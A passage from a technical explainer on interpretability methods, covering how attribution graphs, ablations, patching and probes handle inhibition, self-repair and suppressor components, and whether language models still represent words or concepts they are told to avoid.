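Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the features' activities, and E is an average over many texts. Suppose V is −10 and feature j is inactive whenever i is active. The product aᵢaⱼ is then zero on every text, so a perfect inhibitor gets a score of zero, the same as a feature with no connection.

They acknowledge that the score handles inhibition badly, and that any filter based on features being active together risks the same mistake. If features i and j are never active together, a weight of −10 from i to j could mean that i always suppresses j, or that the two belong to unrelated topics. One could check whether j still receives strong positive links when i is active. If it does, i may well be what keeps j inactive.

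### Explaining a silent feature in an image generator

*DifFRACT*, by Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), applies circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates pictures from text by removing noise in several steps. Each graph breaks down the value of one chosen feature before the activation function, so it can explain a feature that is inactive. For Q, it would list both the +2 and the −4, so an analyst could see what had suppressed Q.

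The analyst still has to choose Q, and only active features can appear as sources. Suppose a feature R would normally inhibit Q, but something else has silenced R. A graph of Q leaves out R, so it doesn't show that R was inhibited. The method also excludes constants that do not depend on the input. If Q's links add up to +1 and its constant is −3, Q is silent even though nothing inhibited it.

A picture in this model has 1,024 positions, and a graph with a separate node for each feature at each position typically has about 10,000 nodes, so Mazur and colleagues add up each feature's links across positions. They note that this can hide cancellations. For example, a feature that contributes +4 in one corner and −4 in another gets a total of zero.

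Researchers tested features chosen from the graphs by changing their activity while the model generated pictures. One experiment aimed to override the colour that the model usually gives an object. People labelled the pictures without knowing which condition each came from. Changing the features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time as the target. The graph thus helps to find useful features to change, but this result doesn't separate the contribution of negative links from that of positive ones.

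### When "inhibitory" means the opposite

Links found by ablation can have a different sign convention. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, by Kendiukhov (2026), studies Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. It reports that 80.1 percent of the links between features in its main experiment are "inhibitory".

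Kendiukhov set one feature to zero, ran the rest of the model, and calculated the change in every later feature:

change = activity after ablation − activity before

The study labels a link inhibitory if ablating one feature lowers another. But this drop means the first feature had been raising the second, which is normally called excitation. For example, if a feature raises another from 2 to 5, ablating it changes the second by 2 − 5 = −3, so the study labels the link inhibitory.

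Reading the links in the usual way therefore reverses the result. The table uses the published percentages with plainer headings. K562 is a laboratory-grown cell line, and the features come from sparse autoencoders.

| Model, cells and autoencoder | Ablation lowered the target (excitation) | Ablation raised the target (inhibition) |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, K562 cells, K562 autoencoder | 80.1% | 19.9% |
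| Geneformer, K562 cells, multi-tissue autoencoder | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| Geneformer, cells from several tissues, multi-tissue autoencoder | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| scGPT, cells from several tissues, multi-tissue autoencoder | 65.5% | 34.5% |

Kendiukhov's explanation of the results fits this reading, but the labels do not. Kendiukhov writes that later features lose activity because they depend on the one removed, and that the "excitatory" links reflect features being released from suppression. Yet Kendiukhov also describes a DNA repair feature as driving a DNA damage response feature through a link with a value of −1.87. The label is misleading, but the measurements are not necessarily wrong.

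Ablation has an advantage here over an attribution graph because it measures features that were silent in the original run. If removing an inhibitor raised Q from 0 to 2, the measured change would be +2. The disadvantage is that each source has to be tested separately, and Kendiukhov tested only 90 to 120 well-labelled features in each experiment.

Some of the apparent inhibition may also come from the autoencoder. Kendiukhov's autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features active at each position. If ablation weakens one of these, another feature can take its place and appear to have been released from inhibition, even if its own input has not changed.

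The signs are also weak evidence about real cells. When an experiment reduced the activity of individual genes, the direction of change matched the model's links for 56.4 percent of gene pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

### Neurons with two signs

A transcoder feature can only be active or inactive, but a neuron in many current language models can also have a negative activation. Its activation is the product of a gate, which controls how much gets through, and a second number, which can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. An activation of +2 adds 2w, while an activation of −2 adds −2w and pushes every logit in the opposite direction.

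Shone and Dunlap's example in Part 1 is a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. An analyst who looked at w alone would probably conclude that the neuron suppresses "John". The example also shows why analysts should not read a negative activation as the absence of a concept.

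Researchers have returned to studying neurons partly because neurons may be easier to understand than they had thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job and another 7 percent had two related ones. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

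A graph that kept only positive activations would leave out an important part of what neurons do, because strong activations of both signs matter. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons have most of their influence in the top 3 percent and the bottom 3 percent of their range. In the model they studied, setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.

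That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 others with the same limit on the rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons on each token, and the largest needed 21.5 percent. But the largest has many more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many on each token. Larger models may therefore need larger graphs, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

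In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built graphs from neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and labelled each neuron with the sign of its activation. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly.

Negative activations complicate the reading of links. Suppose a neuron has an activation of −4, and an earlier neuron contributed −2 of it. The link is negative, but it made the neuron more strongly active on its negative side, so calling it inhibition would be misleading. Arora and colleagues correct for this by calculating

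flow = (link into the neuron / neuron's activation) × neuron's attribution

If the neuron has an attribution of +6 for the output, the flow through this link is (−2 / −4) × 6 = +3, because the earlier neuron supplied half of the activation. A negative flow means that the route lowered the target output, whatever the signs of the activations along the way.

They also repeated an example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, including groups for "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This is a useful replication in an open model of a different size and design, but it doesn't test the circuit for known and unknown names.

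The rule for including neurons in this graph also favoured positive evidence. The target output was the sum of the five highest logits, and a neuron had to contribute at least +0.5 percent of that sum, which excluded neurons with negative scores, however large their effect. A neuron that added 3 to the logit for "Austin" and subtracted 3 from the logit for "Dallas" would also be excluded if both words were in the top five, because its score would be zero. To find neurons that help by lowering the logit for "Dallas", an analyst could instead use the difference between the two logits as the target and keep large scores of either sign.

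## What happens when a suspected suppressor is removed?

A negative score or link suggests that a component lowers a word's logit, and an experiment can test this. If it does, removing the component should raise the logit, and strengthening the component should lower the logit further. Suppose a head has a score of −2 for "Paris", whose logit is 10. If nothing else in the model changes, removing the head should raise the logit to 12, and doubling its output should lower the logit to 8.

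When a suspected suppressor head is removed, other parts of the model usually change too, and the result also depends on what the experimenter puts in the head's place. The answer's score can therefore fail to rise when the head is a real suppressor, and can rise when the removed component supports the answer.

### Ways of changing a component

Besides zero and mean ablation, experimenters use activation patching and steering. In activation patching, they run the model on a second prompt and copy the component's output from that run into the original run. For a sentence about Mary and John, the second prompt might be the same sentence with other names. In steering, they multiply a feature's activity or add a chosen direction to the residual stream, so they can test both halves of the prediction.

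These methods can amount to very different doses of the same change, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false version. Imagine a neuron whose activity is 6 for the true statement and 4 for the false one. If the experimenter sets the activity to v while the model reads the true statement, the dose is

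λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the average of the two activities, here 5, and Δ is the activity for the false statement minus that for the true one, here −2. Leaving the neuron at 6 gives a dose of 1. Setting it to 5 gives 0, which removes the difference between true and false. Copying the 4 from the false statement gives −1. Zero ablation gives −5, so it doesn't just remove the neuron's evidence for "true" but replaces it with five times as much evidence for "false". Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the set of texts is balanced, but it can still be a large dose for a pair whose activities barely differ.

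Patching and ablation can also give conflicting results about whether a component matters. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that every single-component patch can change a model's decision even when no single-component ablation does. For example, suppose a model answers "no" when a score is below zero and "yes" when it is above zero, and two components each contribute −0.5 to the score. Removing either one leaves the score at −0.5, so the answer stays "no". But if each component contributes +1 on another prompt, patching in either one's value from that prompt raises the score to +0.5 and changes the answer to "yes".

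### States the model never normally enters

An intervention can combine values that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a layer that has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and whose normal states fill a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal states, but copying h₁ from the first into the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

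This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But suppose a later unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). Inside the circle, h₁ + h₂ is never more than 1.41, so the unit always outputs 0, but at (1, 1) it outputs 0.5. If this unit happens to raise the word the experimenter expects to rise, the patch will seem to confirm the hypothesis, but through a route the model never uses.

Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention moved real models' internal states outside their normal range, but they stress that this doesn't make the results of those methods wrong. They also note that some experiments multiply features by up to 15, which could move the states much further. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) sets up a way to test methods for detecting false confirmations, in which an intervention succeeds through the wrong mechanism. It adds pathways to a real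 language model that have no effect on ordinary test prompts, so the experimenters know which confirmations are false.

A simpler side effect comes from σ, the number by which the model divides the residual stream before it computes the logits. Removing a component often makes σ smaller, which makes every logit larger, as Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, explain. If nothing else responds, the change in a word's logit is

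(k − 1) × logit + k × change in the component's contribution

where k is the old σ divided by the new one. Suppose a word has a logit of 15, and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head gives k = 1.05, the first term is +0.75 and the second is about −0.53, so the logit rises by about 0.2. The head was supporting the word, but the removal test makes it look like a suppressor.

Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens to which it contributed most. Zero ablation reduced σ, the final LayerNorm's divisor, on all of these tokens. Mean ablation did so on 99 percent, and substituting the head's output from unrelated text did so on 91 percent. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or keeping σ fixed. Measuring the difference between two logits also helps. If two words have logits of 15 and 14, a rescaling that increases both by 5 percent adds 0.75 to the first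 logit but only 0.05 to the difference.

### Self-repair

Suppose one head adds 4 to the logit of the right answer, and a later suppressor subtracts 2 because the answer is already strongly predicted. Together they add 2. Removing the first head takes away its 4, but the suppressor then stops subtracting its 2. The logit falls by only 2, so the effect measured by ablation is half the head's direct contribution.

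The effect of removing the suppressor also depends on the first head. Removing the suppressor raises the answer by 2 if that head is in place, but does nothing if the experimenter has already removed the head.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this pattern in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the model's top word. Ablating a layer usually did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would cause, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated a middle attention layer, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the drop in the top word's logit.

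Part of the repair came from later attention layers that contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. The rest came from late MLP layers that had been lowering the top word's score and now lowered it less, like the suppressor in the example. The model repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected of causing self-repair.

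Rushing and Nanda removed single heads in several models on ordinary text. Self-repair was common but irregular. For the same head, the repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole contribution on another. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least 10 percent of the head's contribution in over 40 percent of cases. Many such neurons had negative scores that moved closer to zero when the head was removed.

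McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair in GPT-2 Small comes from copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a word that earlier parts of the model have copied from the text. On the task with two names, they removed the name mover heads and recorded how much each later head's contribution changed. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two main suppressors, accounted for 39 percent of the total. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which had contributed little before the removal but copied the right name after it.

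A larger accounting by Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, uses the same task and splits the result exactly:

fall in output = contribution removed − suppression released − backup − change due to σ

In the example with 4 and 2, this is 2 = 4 − 2 − 0 − 0. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, backup from other components for 0.51, and the change in σ for the remaining 0.14.

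The balance varied greatly across the Pythia models. The table compares the smallest and largest models tested, each with enough heads removed to take away 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name over the wrong one.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Share of the loss remaining after suppression weakened | 27% | almost 90% |
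| Final change in the right name's lead | +0.05 | −0.38 |

In the smallest model, removing heads that supported the right name slightly increased that name's lead. Someone relying on the removal test alone would conclude that these heads were suppressors. In the largest model, removing such heads lowered the lead, so the test at least gave the right sign. The trend was similar in another model family, OPT, but it concerns one simple task, so it doesn't show that larger models show less self-repair in general.

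### Opposition that was there all along

The word "repair" suggests that the model reacts to damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the response is already present in the undamaged model. For each later unit, they measured its contribution to the right verdict, true or false, while they changed the dose in the one or two neurons that mattered most. The contribution roughly followed a straight line:

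contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes at a neutral dose of 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the main neurons. If γ is negative, the unit opposes their signal and is called a counterweight. A unit with own = 0 and γ = −0.5 contributes −0.5 in the normal model, where λ is 1. Removing the signal brings this to 0, and reversing the signal brings it to +0.5. The unit follows the same rule throughout, although it seems to be compensating for the change.

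Of 81 later units that the main neurons could influence, 52 were counterweights, 16 had a positive slope and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted to three doses predicted results at doses in between, with a typical error of 9 percent of each unit's range. This is good evidence against a switch that turns on only when something breaks, but it applies only to doses between −1 and 1. The line flattens beyond that range. All four models performed the same true-or-false task, and the units came from a list chosen for weights that favoured or opposed words related to truth.

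A negative slope also doesn't mean that a unit lowers the answer in normal use. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the unit contributes nothing at a dose of 1 and +0.5 at a dose of 0. A backup head behaves this way. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the name task in GPT-2 Small followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. To show that any of them is a suppressor, an experimenter would also need to show that its contribution is negative in the intact model.

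### Suppressors with backups

A suppressor can have a backup. Suppose a head lowers a word's logit by 2, but when it is removed, a second suppressor becomes more active and lowers the logit by an extra 1.2. Removing the first head then raises the logit by only 0.8. If the second suppressor made up for the full 2, removing the first head would not change the logit.

McDougall and colleagues found signs that when attention head 10.7 suppresses a word, head 11.10 has less to suppress because the model already predicts that word less strongly. They left 10.7's direct effect on the output in place but kept its output from reaching later components, which made the model's predictions worse. When they let 11.10 receive 10.7's output again, the model's error rose only about half as much. This fits the idea that 11.10 had been suppressing the same words a second time, although a different measure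 of the change in predictions barely moved.

Removing both heads together would avoid the problem in this case, but only because researchers already know about the second head. Alternatively, an experimenter can hold all later components at their original values while removing the first head. This isolates the first head's direct effect, but it puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself.

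### Opposition that only clears up

Some components lower a word's logit only because they are deleting what an earlier component wrote. Janiak and colleagues found six such heads in a four-layer model, all erasing the output of a first-layer head. Normally, about 12 percent of that output was left after the six heads acted. When Janiak and colleagues stopped the six heads from reading it, 91 percent was left. So the erasing heads were responding to the earlier head, and their negative scores largely mirrored its positive ones.

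The removal test can't distinguish a suppressor from heads that erase an early head's output. If the early head adds 1 to the logit for "bottom" and the erasing heads subtract 0.9, removing the erasing heads raises the logit by 0.9, just as removing a suppressor would. Removing both the early head and the erasing heads lowers the logit by only 0.1, if no other component uses the early head's output. That result shows that the two contributions are related, but copy suppression would produce a similar result because it also depends on an earlier component.

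The two heads differ in whether their effect depends on the text. Head 10.7 responds to the word the model has copied, while the early head in the four-layer model favoured "bottom" even when it read unrelated text. An experimenter should therefore repeat the test both on prompts where the word is a plausible answer and on prompts where it isn't.

In larger models, layers may often clear up what earlier layers wrote. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five families, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

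Patrawala and colleagues checked that one layer was responding to the other by changing the first layer's contribution. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, some layers added to the missing direction. The correction also varied by direction. For some directions, adding one unit made the next layer subtract about one unit, fully erasing the addition. For others, the next layer added about half a unit more.

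They suggest that a layer adds several possible readings of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million" before the next layer removes the first two. If so, some of this opposition would help interpret the text as well as free space. They have not tested this directly, and the main support is that corrections are more frequent on numbers and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context, and become more frequent later in a text.

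Steering also becomes harder if the next layer cancels part of whatever the experimenter adds. A small addition may then have no effect, and one large enough to have an effect may disturb the model in other ways.

### Removing an answer is easier than installing one

An experimenter who strengthens a suspected suppressor and sees the answer disappear needs to know how often that would happen anyway. Birardi and Paulo (2026) provide a useful comparison in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They sorted the features in attribution graphs into groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin", and used these groups to change the answers of the small model Gemma-2-2B. For example, to change the answer from the capital of Texas to the capital of another state, they counteracted the Texas features and strongly amplified the other state's features.

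Each swap was repeated with random features from outside the labelled groups, matching the number of chosen features in each layer. The table shows how often the original answer disappeared at the standard strength, and how often the intended new answer appeared.

| Question | Original gone, chosen features | Original gone, random features | New answer, chosen features | New answer, random features |
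|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

In three of the four sets of questions, changing random features removed the original answer more often than changing the chosen ones did. The disappearance of "Austin" is therefore very weak evidence that the changed features had anything to do with Austin. The appearance of "Sacramento" in its place is much better evidence. Birardi and Paulo explain that almost any sufficiently broad disruption can remove an answer, but producing a specific new one requires features that carry that answer and raise it above all others.

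However, the control's random swaps also amplified features to 20 times their original strength, which alone may have disrupted the output. The results don't show how often an answer disappears if random features are removed without amplifying any, which would be the closer comparison for most ablation studies.

The result depended on the strength of the push. In one set of swaps to Oklahoma, the standard strength of 20 typically produced a fragment of computer code followed by "Oklahoma, is Tulsa", the wrong city. At a strength of 5, the model gave the correct capital, Oklahoma City. When Birardi and Paulo adjusted the strength and the choice of groups for each pair, the chosen features produced the new capital in 72.8 percent of state swaps. Another control used the most influential features in the graph, adding them until their total influence matched that of the chosen set. It succeeded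 in only 4.2 percent of swaps, so high influence on the output doesn't explain why the chosen features worked.

### Which controls make the claim specific?

General damage to the model can produce both effects expected from removing a suppressor. A strong push in almost any direction can make the top answer disappear, as the random features did. Damage that makes the model less certain also makes unlikely words more likely, even if nothing was suppressing them.

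Comparison words guard against this. If a component suppresses "Paris", removing it should raise the logit of "Paris" much more than the logits of other words that started at a similar value. The Sudoku experiment by Kniazev and Fijalkow used illegal moves outside the head's own region as this type of control.

Comparison components are just as important, and they should come from the same layers and be changed in the same way. The size of the change to the residual stream should also match, because removing a suspected suppressor with an unusually large output will change σ more than removing the same number of other components.

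Weakening and strengthening a component in small steps is more informative than deleting it outright. If the component suppresses a word, that word should become gradually more likely as the experimenter weakens the component and less likely as the experimenter strengthens it, while the component's activity stays within its range on real prompts. Patching in activity from a closely matched prompt makes it easier to stay within that range than zero ablation does.

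It also helps to run each removal twice, once with later components and σ fixed at their original values and once with everything free to change. The first run tests the component's direct effect on the word, and the difference between the runs measures the effect of changes in later components and σ. If the word's score rises only in the second run, the component may still inhibit the word through later parts of the model, but the rise could also come from self-repair or σ.

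The experimenter then has to distinguish suppression of an answer from erasure by varying the text and finding out when the effect occurs. A component that passes all these checks lowers a particular word's score under known conditions, but the checks don't show why the model learned to lower it.

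## If a model avoids saying something, has it stopped representing it?

Suppose someone asks a language model, "How can we share this loaf? Do not mention knives", and it answers, "Tear it into pieces." The word "knife" could be missing for three reasons, and a low logit for "knife" is compatible with all of them. The model may not have represented knives while it wrote the answer. It may have represented a knife as the obvious tool but kept the word out of its output. Or it may have represented the condition "without a knife" and produced an answer that fits it.

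Here, a model represents a concept if its internal activity merely carries information about it. Many experiments on avoidance show that this information is present without showing that the model uses it.

### How models process "not"

*How Language Models Process Negation* tested six models with about 7 billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in a word like "not". For example, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should lead to "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should lead to "dog".

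The models gave the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one in 92 to 97 percent of cases with "indeed", but in only 45 to 58 percent with "not". Still, "not" moved the difference between the two logits in the right direction in at least 95 percent of pairs, so the models were not ignoring it. For example, if "not" cuts the lead of "frog" over "dog" from 5 logits to 1, the model still answers wrongly even though the word has had a large effect.

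Some later attention heads caused part of the problem by promoting words that often occur with "amphibian", whether or not the prompt contained "not". In the study, blocking the heads after a certain layer from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt raised accuracy on the "not" prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent in Mistral-7B. The improved figures are for the layer that worked best on these same prompts, so they are probably a little too high.

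A model could process "not an amphibian" in two ways. It could raise the logits of many animals and then lower those of amphibians, which is suppression. Or it could form a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly raises the logits of words like "dog" and "mammal".

In Llama, information about "not" reached the position of the word "amphibian" by about layer 4 of 32. Attention around layer 14 then carried information about the whole phrase to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Blocking attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on the "not" prompts. Blocking it around layer 17 increased accuracy, because some of the heads that promote "frog" are in those layers.

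The study used the logit lens, which compares a model's intermediate activity with the stored direction for each word, to find out what the attention layers contributed. Attention promoted "solid" for "not a gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". Another language model then checked the ten most promoted and ten most demoted tokens in each layer from 10 to 18. At least one promoted token fitted the negated phrase in over 80 percent of examples. In over 30 percent, at least one demoted token was related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". Both counts peaked at layer 14.

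The MLP layers that follow showed a similar pattern. In about 20 examples checked by hand, the study found 13 interpretable features that promoted suitable words, such as "Windows" for operating systems that are not open source. The words these features demoted mostly made no sense.

The study concludes that models use both mechanisms, mainly construction. There is good evidence that construction happens, but weaker evidence that it matters more. The percentages count examples with a recognisable word and do not measure how much each mechanism changed the answer. Far more words fit "not an amphibian" than are related to "amphibian", so a match is easier to find among the promoted words. Blocking attention at layer 14 also removes both mechanisms at once, whereas a direct comparison would remove each separately.

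A model can make a word less likely by promoting an alternative, without suppressing the word itself. For example, if "not" raises the logit of "dog" and leaves that of "frog" unchanged, softmax makes "frog" less probable.

A low logit is also an unreliable sign of rejection. "Teapot" has a low logit after both prompts because nothing raised it. A high logit for "frog" after "not" doesn't show that the model failed to detect the negation, since another part of the model may have outweighed its effect.

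### The white bear study

An instruction not to mention something is different from a statement that it is false, because what the model has to avoid saying may be true and relevant. *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (1987) studied a similar problem in people. Participants said their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and they could not keep the thought away. When they were then asked to think about the bear, they did so more than people who had been free to think about it from the start.

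Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar in language models. They used 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and wrote five versions of each of 136 prompts. These are the versions of "Describe an arctic environment":

| Version | Added instruction |
|---|---|
| Concept never raised | None |
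| Request | Include white bear in the description. |
| Direct ban | Do not mention white bear. |
| Indirect ban | Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions. |
| Unrelated ban | Do not mention flowers. |

For each concept and layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity h and returns a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

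Here w and b are numbers learned from examples with and without the concept, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A high score means the activity resembles that for examples with the concept.

The table shows the average scores for three models. The effect size is the average gap between the indirect ban and the prompt that never raises the concept, divided by its standard deviation, at the layer where the gap was largest. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

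| Model | Never raised | Indirect ban | Request | Largest gap | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.25 |
| Mistral | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.33 |
| Gemma | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 1.53 |

In all three models, banning the concept produced a much higher score than not raising it, even though the analysis included only answers that avoided the concept. The score was still lower than when the model was asked to include the concept, so Ramnauth and Scassellati don't claim to have found the stronger human effect, in which trying to suppress a thought makes it more active than it would otherwise be.

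### What the probes detected

A ban has to name or describe what it forbids, and these scores were averages over the whole text, including the instruction. The probes may therefore have detected the words of the ban rather than anything the model did with them.

The results at layer 0, which holds the stored vectors for the words before the model has processed them, are strong evidence for this. When Ramnauth and Scassellati read Llama's activity there at the words for the concept, the direct ban and the request both scored 0.80, and the prompt that never raised the concept scored 0.22. Mistral's largest gap in the table is also at layer 0. The indirect ban doesn't contain the words "white bear", but "white", "mammal" and "arctic" were apparently enough for the probe to detect the concept.

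Reading only the last token avoids averaging over the instruction, but the score may then depend on word order. The largest gap was at layer 3 of Llama, where the direct ban scored 0.67 and the prompt without the concept scored 0.39. The request scored only 0.37. If the score measured how strongly the model was representing a white bear, it should have been higher for the request than for the prompt without the concept. The ban ends with "white bear", while the request continues with "in the description", which puts the concept further from the last token.

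Ramnauth and Scassellati also tested whether the banned concept influenced the answers by measuring how similar in meaning each answer was to the concept. The average similarity was 0.273 when the prompt didn't raise the concept and 0.285 when it directly banned the concept, a small increase (effect size 0.23). But the average was even higher, 0.297, when the prompt banned something unrelated, so the increase is weak evidence that the concept leaked into the answers.

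They report that no answer named the concept under either ban, but this is probably because they excluded the ones that did. The results cover 375 answers for the direct ban and 408 for the prompts without one, so the model may have broken the direct ban about 8 percent of the time.

The study shows that a ban leaves a detectable trace in the model, which is unsurprising because the ban is part of the input. It doesn't show that the model reasons with the banned concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their experiments can't determine whether the representation helps the model obey or merely accompanies obedience.

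### Reading the words the model writes

A better test is to examine the model's internal activity while it writes words unrelated to the banned concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", and compared the activity at each copied word with the model's usual activity for that concept.

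The concept was weaker when models were told not to think about it than when they were told to, but in most models it was still stronger than unrelated concepts. In recent models such as Claude Opus 4.1, it faded to the baseline by the last layer, while in the older Claude 3 models some of it remained. We would expect the recent models' pattern if a model represents a concept but keeps it out of the output.

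Lindsey also tried prompts that mentioned the word without giving an instruction about it, such as "I don't often think about aquariums". The positive and negative versions of these prompts differed little or not at all. The gap between "think" and "don't think" therefore depends on the instruction, not just on the negative word.

When a model is told not to think about a concept, whatever representation of it remains could still come from the instruction mentioning it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, supports this explanation. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activity at one layer would affect the words the model says now or later, averaged over many texts. When Claude models copied text without any instruction about a concept, the concept almost never appeared in the lens's readings. Telling them to ignore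 the concept made it appear sometimes, though much less often than telling them to think about it. But merely mentioning the concept could have almost as strong an effect as telling the model to focus on it.

The trace isn't inevitable either. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that most of 25 open models, when told not to think about a concept, could reduce its activation to or below its level when they were given no instruction.

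*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a test that prompted models to think of a sport without naming it. One model described a boot hitting "a sphere", and in a middle layer the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54. The logit lens found only punctuation at the same point. This is a clear example of withheld content, but it is a single reading chosen as an illustration. It also shows that one tool can miss a concept another finds, so a probe's negative result is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

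### Changing the represented concept

To show that a model uses a representation, an experimenter has to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport and then named it. The Jacobian lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When the experimenters swapped the internal direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials.

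The experimenters then divided each concept's representation into a part that the Jacobian lens could read and a remainder. The readable part made up only 6 to 7 percent of the representation's variance, but swapping it worked in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. A probe that reads all of the activity could therefore detect a concept mainly from parts that have little effect on what the model says. However, the model was about to name the concept in these trials, so the result may not apply to a concept that it has to avoid. An outside reviewer invited by Anthropic accepts the paper's key claims and expects the lens to be useful but limited (*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*).

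In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) intervened while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was following a ban on a particular word. Each of the 2,500 prompts had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and an instruction not to use that word. The model broke the ban 5 percent of the time when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and 44 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.8.

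When the model obeyed, the logit lens showed the forbidden word becoming more likely until about layer 25 (layers are numbered 0 to 27) and then less likely. This suggests the model had the word available and suppressed it in the last few layers. Rana tested the role of these layers by copying the residual stream from a run without the ban into the run with the ban, at the position where the answer begins.

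When the model had obeyed the ban, copying in activity from a run without the ban after layer 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.38. This was bound to happen because no layers remained to change the output. Copying the activity after layer 25 is more informative because the last two layers could still read the ban in the prompt. This raised the probability by at most 0.07, so those layers removed most of the effect and can suppress a word even when the activity they receive comes from a run without the ban. When the model had broken the ban, copying the same activity lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that naming the word in the ban had sometimes made it more likely.

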